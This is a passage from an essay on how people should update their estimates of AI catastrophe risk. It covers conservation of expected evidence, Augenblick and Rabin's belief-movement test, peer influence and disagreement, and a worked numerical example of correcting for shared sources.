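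The rule applies only to people who trust their later judgement. Carlsmith gives the example of someone afraid of flying who knows that a crash will seem much more likely once they are on the plane. They have no reason to raise their estimate at home. A newcomer to the alignment community might expect the arguments alone to raise her estimate from 5% to 10% on average, and her new friends' alarm to raise it further, to 20%. She should move to 10% now and try not to let her friends' alarm raise it further.

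The average rise at the Harvard event, for instance, was equivalent to a likelihood ratio of about 1.3. Someone with an estimate of 5% who thought the whole rise was justified could raise their estimate to 6.4% without attending. If they then attended, they should raise it further only if the case was stronger than they had expected, and lower it if the case was weaker.

### Why a group's rise can be predictable and still rational

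The rule fixes the average of a person's future estimates, but not the direction in which they will probably move. Carlsmith borrows an example from Katja Grace about people in a boat on a river. They think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead, and a 10% chance that it is deadly if it exists, so they put their risk of death at 8%. If there is no waterfall, a sign after one mile will say so. They have an 80% chance of seeing no sign, which would raise their estimate to 10%, and a 20% chance of seeing one, which would lower it to zero. The average is still 8%, although most people in such boats will become more worried.

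Someone who thinks that very capable AI will probably arrive this century and carries a small risk is in a similar position. They should expect to worry more as the AI gets closer, and less later if it proves safe. But this explains only modest rises. The people in the boat should not jump to 50% when they see no sign, because they had expected not to see one.

An observer may also know more than the group does. Suppose a hundred newcomers at 5% are about to read the same book. Each thinks the book is equally likely to make a strong case, which would move them to 8%, or a weak one, which would move them to 2%. An observer who has read the book knows the case is strong and can predict that all hundred will rise. None of them has broken the rule. The rises all depend on how strong one book turned out to be, so they aren't a hundred independent results and don't show that the newcomers were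 biased.

Once the next newcomers hear from the observer what happened to the first hundred, they know that the book raises estimates. It would then be inconsistent for them to start reading at 5% while expecting to finish at 8%. They should either move to 8% at once or decide that some of the earlier readers' rise was a mistake.

### Testing whether beliefs move too much

The rule also limits how often people can change their minds back and forth. One of Carlsmith's readers considered someone who swings between 20% and 30%. Each rise should have at most a two-thirds chance, and each fall at most a seven-eighths chance. Ten full swings in a row should therefore happen less than once in 200 cases.

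Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, developed a general test of this kind, which appeared in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2021. It needs only a record of someone's probabilities over time, and the researchers don't have to know what the right answer was. They use two quantities:

movement = the sum of the squared changes in probability

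uncertainty = p × (1 − p)

If someone starts from a sound prior and follows Bayes' rule, the expected movement in their beliefs equals the expected fall in their uncertainty. On average, then, their estimates should move a lot only if they end up much less uncertain.

Two coin tosses show how this works. Before the first toss, the probability of two heads is 25%, and the uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75, or 3/16. If the first coin lands tails, the probability drops to zero, a movement of 0.25², or 1/16. If it lands heads, the probability rises to 50% and then goes to either 100% or zero, a total movement of 0.25² + 0.5², or 5/16. The average of 1/16 and 5/16 is 3/16, which equals the initial uncertainty.

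Someone who starts at 5% has an uncertainty of 0.0475. Uncertainty can't fall below zero, so their expected movement is at most 0.0475, however long they spend in the alignment community. If they go from 5% to 20%, then to 40%, then back to 20%, the squared changes are 0.0225, 0.04 and 0.04. Their total movement is 0.1025, more than twice the maximum expected movement. They are also less certain than when they started, since uncertainty at 20% is 0.16.

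One such path doesn't show that someone reasoned badly, since a perfect reasoner could follow exactly this one up to about 9% of the time. On Augenblick and Rabin's simplest test, a single person who started at 5% would need a total movement of 0.95, or about two dozen moves between 20% and 40%, before researchers could reject good reasoning with 95% confidence. But if many people who started at 5% had an average total movement of 0.1025, that would be a sign of overreaction.

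The test mainly detects drift towards 50%, where uncertainty is greatest, so it would give opposite results for different groups that had drifted too far. Newcomers who regularly rose from 5% to 30% would show too much movement. Members of a sceptical department who regularly slid from 5% to 0.5% would show too little, because their uncertainty would fall by about 0.043 with a movement of only 0.002. People who regularly went from 60% to 90% would also show too little.

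Nobody seems to have the data to run this test on p(doom). Augenblick and Rabin recommend it only when total movement in the dataset is at least 3. At 0.0475 per person, that requires more than sixty people, and probably many more, because nobody is about to learn for certain whether catastrophe will happen. Anyone running the test would have to compare movement with the actual change in uncertainty, which may be an increase.

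Finding people whose evidence was independent would be harder. Sixty colleagues who all changed their estimates after the same AI release are close to a single case. Researchers would need people who joined in different years and places, and would have to ask them the same question at regular intervals, starting before they joined and continuing after they left. They would also have to limit random variation in the answers, since large errors can be mistaken for real changes in people's estimates. Carlsmith describes days when he can't see how things could go well and others when the whole argument seems oddly specific. Grace's explanation is that people can keep only some of the evidence in mind at once.

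Even a clear result would have two possible explanations. Newcomers may have overreacted to the arguments, or their initial 5% may have been too low, in which case they would also move towards 50% if they were learning soundly. The test can show that someone's earlier and later estimates are inconsistent, but not which of them is wrong.

People do overreact on ordinary questions. Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than 3,000 forecasters and nearly 300 geopolitical events from 2011 to 2014, and found 20% more movement than there should have been. Forecasters who moved a lot on one event tended to do so on others, so researchers could measure people's usual overreaction on short-term questions before asking them about AI. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) reports that people react too much to weak evidence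 and too little to strong evidence, in a controlled experiment and in betting and financial markets. Members of the alignment community encounter a lot of weak evidence in daily life, such as a friend's remark or a worrying anecdote, and may well overreact to it. They and their critics may also both react too little to strong evidence.

### When is company a reason for doubt?

The philosopher G. A. Cohen chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate study in 1961, more or less on a whim. He later realised that Oxford-trained philosophers tended to accept the distinction between truths that depend only on meaning, such as "bachelors are unmarried", and truths that depend on the world. Harvard-trained philosophers tended to reject it, although both groups knew the same arguments. It disturbed Cohen that he might accept the distinction only because he had gone to Oxford. Someone who took a job in Berkeley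 instead of a post in a machine-learning department might have the same worry about their p(doom).

In *Lucky to be rational*, Elga (2008) argues that the right adjustment depends on how someone's peers influenced their thinking. That influence may have made the person break their own standards of reasoning, for example by accepting a weak argument because respected colleagues accepted it. Elga compares this to a pilot who calculates that she has enough fuel and then notices that she is flying high enough to risk oxygen deprivation, which impairs judgement without making people feel ill. She should lose confidence in the calculation, even if she did it perfectly.

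The company someone keeps may instead have given them different standards, which they then applied correctly. Elga thinks this is no special reason for doubt. It is unsettling only because it reminds people that nobody can prove their basic standards right from the outside. A newcomer who normally rejects five-step arguments about the future, but accepts this one because her friends do, is like the pilot. A newcomer whom the community has convinced to give such arguments more weight in general has changed her standards, and on Elga's view she could keep her estimate.

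That seems too generous. In *Luck, Rationality, and Explanation*, a reply to Elga, Schechter imagines learning that God gave him his standards of reasoning. This is reassuring if God chose the correct standards out of kindness, but alarming if God tossed coins to choose among many sets, only one of which is correct. He follows his standards perfectly in both cases, but in the second he has no explanation of why they would be reliable. Schechter concludes that people should often lower their confidence when they learn something like the second case. The newcomer therefore needs an explanation of why the community would have taught her good standards, and so does someone trained in a sceptical department.

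*Irrelevant Influences* (Vavova 2016) offers a more practical rule, that people should revise a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken about it. An independent reason is one that doesn't rest on the belief in question or on the arguments for it. Vavova imagines an experiment in which participants read data on whether pets help chronically ill patients, then learn that hidden images had primed half of them to misread the data. A participant can't argue that the data really were convincing and that she must therefore have been in the unprimed half, because there is a 50% chance that she misjudged those same data.

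The experimenter might also have been primed, but she has no evidence that she was, so she can keep believing her own reading. Learning that other people would have judged differently is not, by itself, a reason to distrust one's own judgement. We can always imagine someone with a different upbringing who disagrees, and if that were enough to undermine a belief, it would undermine almost all of them.

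The philosopher Roger White thinks that any real worry about such influences is a worry about disagreement. Vavova replies that the worry can remain when nobody disagrees. If a dictator had brainwashed the whole population, anyone who found out would not be reassured that everyone agreed. Similarly, universal agreement that AI risk is high, or that it is low, would be little comfort if everyone had heard only one side.

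A newcomer has some independent reasons for doubt. Like-minded groups tend to drift toward more extreme views, and one-sided arguments can persuade people of falsehoods. She can't answer these points by saying that the arguments for AI risk are good, because both points cast doubt on her judgement of those arguments. But the same points apply just as much to a machine-learning department whose members all find the danger far-fetched.

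Independent reasons can also favour one group over the other. Vavova suggests that Cohen could have worried less if Harvard's leading philosopher had been charismatic and Oxford's dull, or if gurus had more influence in small, concentrated communities. On the second reason, the alignment community's estimates should be discounted more than those of a large, scattered profession. They should be discounted less if its members read their critics more often than the critics read them, and researchers could check those reading habits without settling how dangerous AI is.

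Vavova's rule leaves open how far to revise. Sometimes a person can't tell how strong an influence was, or whether there was one. Yarandi calls these grey cases in *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors* and argues that they give people a reason to address the worry, but not to give up the belief. A newcomer could, for example, spend a month reading the best sceptical writing before changing her estimate again.

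### Disagreement between equals

Someone revising her estimate will sooner or later meet an epistemic peer, a person just as intelligent and well informed, whose estimate is far from hers. On conciliatory views, she should move her estimate a good way towards the peer's, just as two friends who split a restaurant bill evenly and calculate shares of $43 and $45 should both become less sure of their answers. On steadfast views, a person who reasoned correctly may keep her conclusion, because the peer's mistake doesn't weaken the evidence.

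Steadfastness is hard to defend because both friends feel they reasoned correctly. Vavova argues that anyone who ignored all evidence about their own reliability could keep trusting a belief after learning that a hypnotist had planted it. She notes that the philosopher Thomas Kelly once took a similar position on disagreement but later retreated from it. Conciliation seems to undermine itself, since many able philosophers reject it and those who accept it should therefore lose confidence in it.

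A measure independent of p(doom) would be a better way to decide who counts as a peer on AI risk, because choosing peers by their p(doom) is circular. Specialists and superforecasters did about equally well on the short-term questions of the 2022 tournament. This gives each group some reason to treat the other as peers, but it doesn't prove that they are equally good at judging the distant future.

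Even a firm believer in conciliation would have to decide how to average the estimates, because the conciliatory view doesn't determine which method is right. For the final estimates of the two camps of 2023, the midpoint in percentage points is about 10%, but averaging the logarithms of the odds gives 1.7%.

### Can reasonable people polarize?

Kelly has also defended people who become more confident in their original opinion after reading mixed evidence, as the students in the 1979 death penalty experiment said they had. People examine unwelcome studies more closely, so they find more real flaws in them and more alternative explanations for their results. Ignoring a flaw they have found would be unreasonable. Two people who read the same studies can therefore end up with different total evidence, and each can respond correctly to the evidence they have.

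Suppose a worried reader sees an alarming study with a likelihood ratio of 2 and a reassuring one with a ratio of ½. Taken at face value, they cancel out. She then spends an hour on the reassuring study and finds a flaw that weakens its ratio to 0.8, so the two studies together now multiply her odds by 1.6. A sceptic who spends the hour on the alarming study might find a similar flaw that weakens its ratio from 2 to 1.25, so the two together would multiply his odds by about 0.6.

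The main objection is that people who know they search unevenly should allow for it. If the worried reader thinks an hour on the alarming study would probably have revealed a flaw of the same size, she should treat its ratio as 1.25. The two studies then cancel out again. Kelly's account excuses only people who don't realise they are searching unevenly, not someone who has just read about it.

Another philosopher, Kevin Dorst, argues that people may be rational even when they can predict how their own opinions will drift. His account depends on ambiguous evidence, which leaves people unsure how they should respond to it. In one of his examples, someone tosses a coin and shows a player a string of letters with gaps, such as C_ND_E. The string can be completed into a word if the coin landed heads, but not if it landed tails. A player who finds a word knows that the coin landed heads. A player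 who finds none has some evidence for tails, but can't easily tell how much.

If players find half the words that exist, a player who found none and calculated perfectly would put heads at one in three. The average estimate over all outcomes would then be 50%, as the rule requires. But an ordinary player who found none may suspect that the letters do form a word and put heads at 40%. The average is then 55%, so players move towards heads on average, even though most of them know more than before. If the word appears only on tails, they move towards tails instead. Dorst proves that a series of such steps can polarize people predictably even when each step, taken alone, should be expected to make them more accurate.

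The debate about AI has a similar asymmetry. A worried person who looks for ways that AI could escape control knows when she has found one, but if she finds none, she can't tell whether the system is safe or she has missed something. A sceptic who looks for holes in the argument can likewise recognise a hole, but can't tell whether finding none means the argument is sound. Each could drift towards what they are looking for without being careless.

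However, a player who has done hundreds of these puzzles knows that she finds about half the words, so when she finds none she can calculate the one-in-three chance that she missed one, and the drift disappears. Dorst's defence is therefore most convincing where people have no record of how often they miss things, as with AI catastrophe. But even there, learning that searches like one's own tend to raise estimates is a reason to give more weight to the searches that find nothing.

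### A newcomer's adjustment

In an example with invented numbers, a newcomer initially puts the probability of AI catastrophe at 5%. In her first year she hears six independent arguments that catastrophe is likely, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, and one equally strong argument against it. She also makes four worried friends and counts each friend's opinion as a likelihood ratio of 2. Multiplying these ratios raises her odds about 120-fold, to a probability of 86%.

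She first asks her friends how they came to be worried. Three were persuaded by a book that contains the same six arguments, which she has already counted, so they add almost nothing. The fourth became worried after running experiments that she hasn't seen, so she keeps that friend's ratio of 2. Her estimate falls to 44%.

Next she allows for the one-sided pool of arguments by spending a month reading sceptics. She finds three more arguments against catastrophe, as strong as the others, so she now has six for and four against, a net ratio of 2.25. With the fourth friend's opinion, her odds are 4.5 times what they were at the start, and her estimate is 19%. If she suspected that there were two more good objections that nobody had written down, her estimate would fall to about 10%.

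A second newcomer also starts at 5% but joins a department where nobody is worried. He hears six arguments against catastrophe and one for it, and has four unworried friends, three of whom are repeating the same lecture. He should make the same corrections as the first.

| | Worried company | Reassuring company |
|---|---|---|
| Counting everything | 86% | 0.04% |
| Counting shared sources once | 44% | 0.3% |
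| Adding the other side's arguments | 19% | 1.2% |

Someone who discounted only the influence of worried people would leave the second newcomer's estimate at 0.04%. That estimate should rise about 27-fold, a proportionally larger correction than the first newcomer's. If the two pooled everything they knew and found it evenly balanced, both would return to 5%.

They would still have to ask where the 5% came from. Many people take their first estimate from a survey, a teacher or the general opinion in their profession, so it may also need correcting for shared sources and missing arguments. If the newcomer chose 5% because most researchers give about that figure, she has already counted their opinion, and shouldn't count it again by lowering her estimate because they disagree with her new friends.
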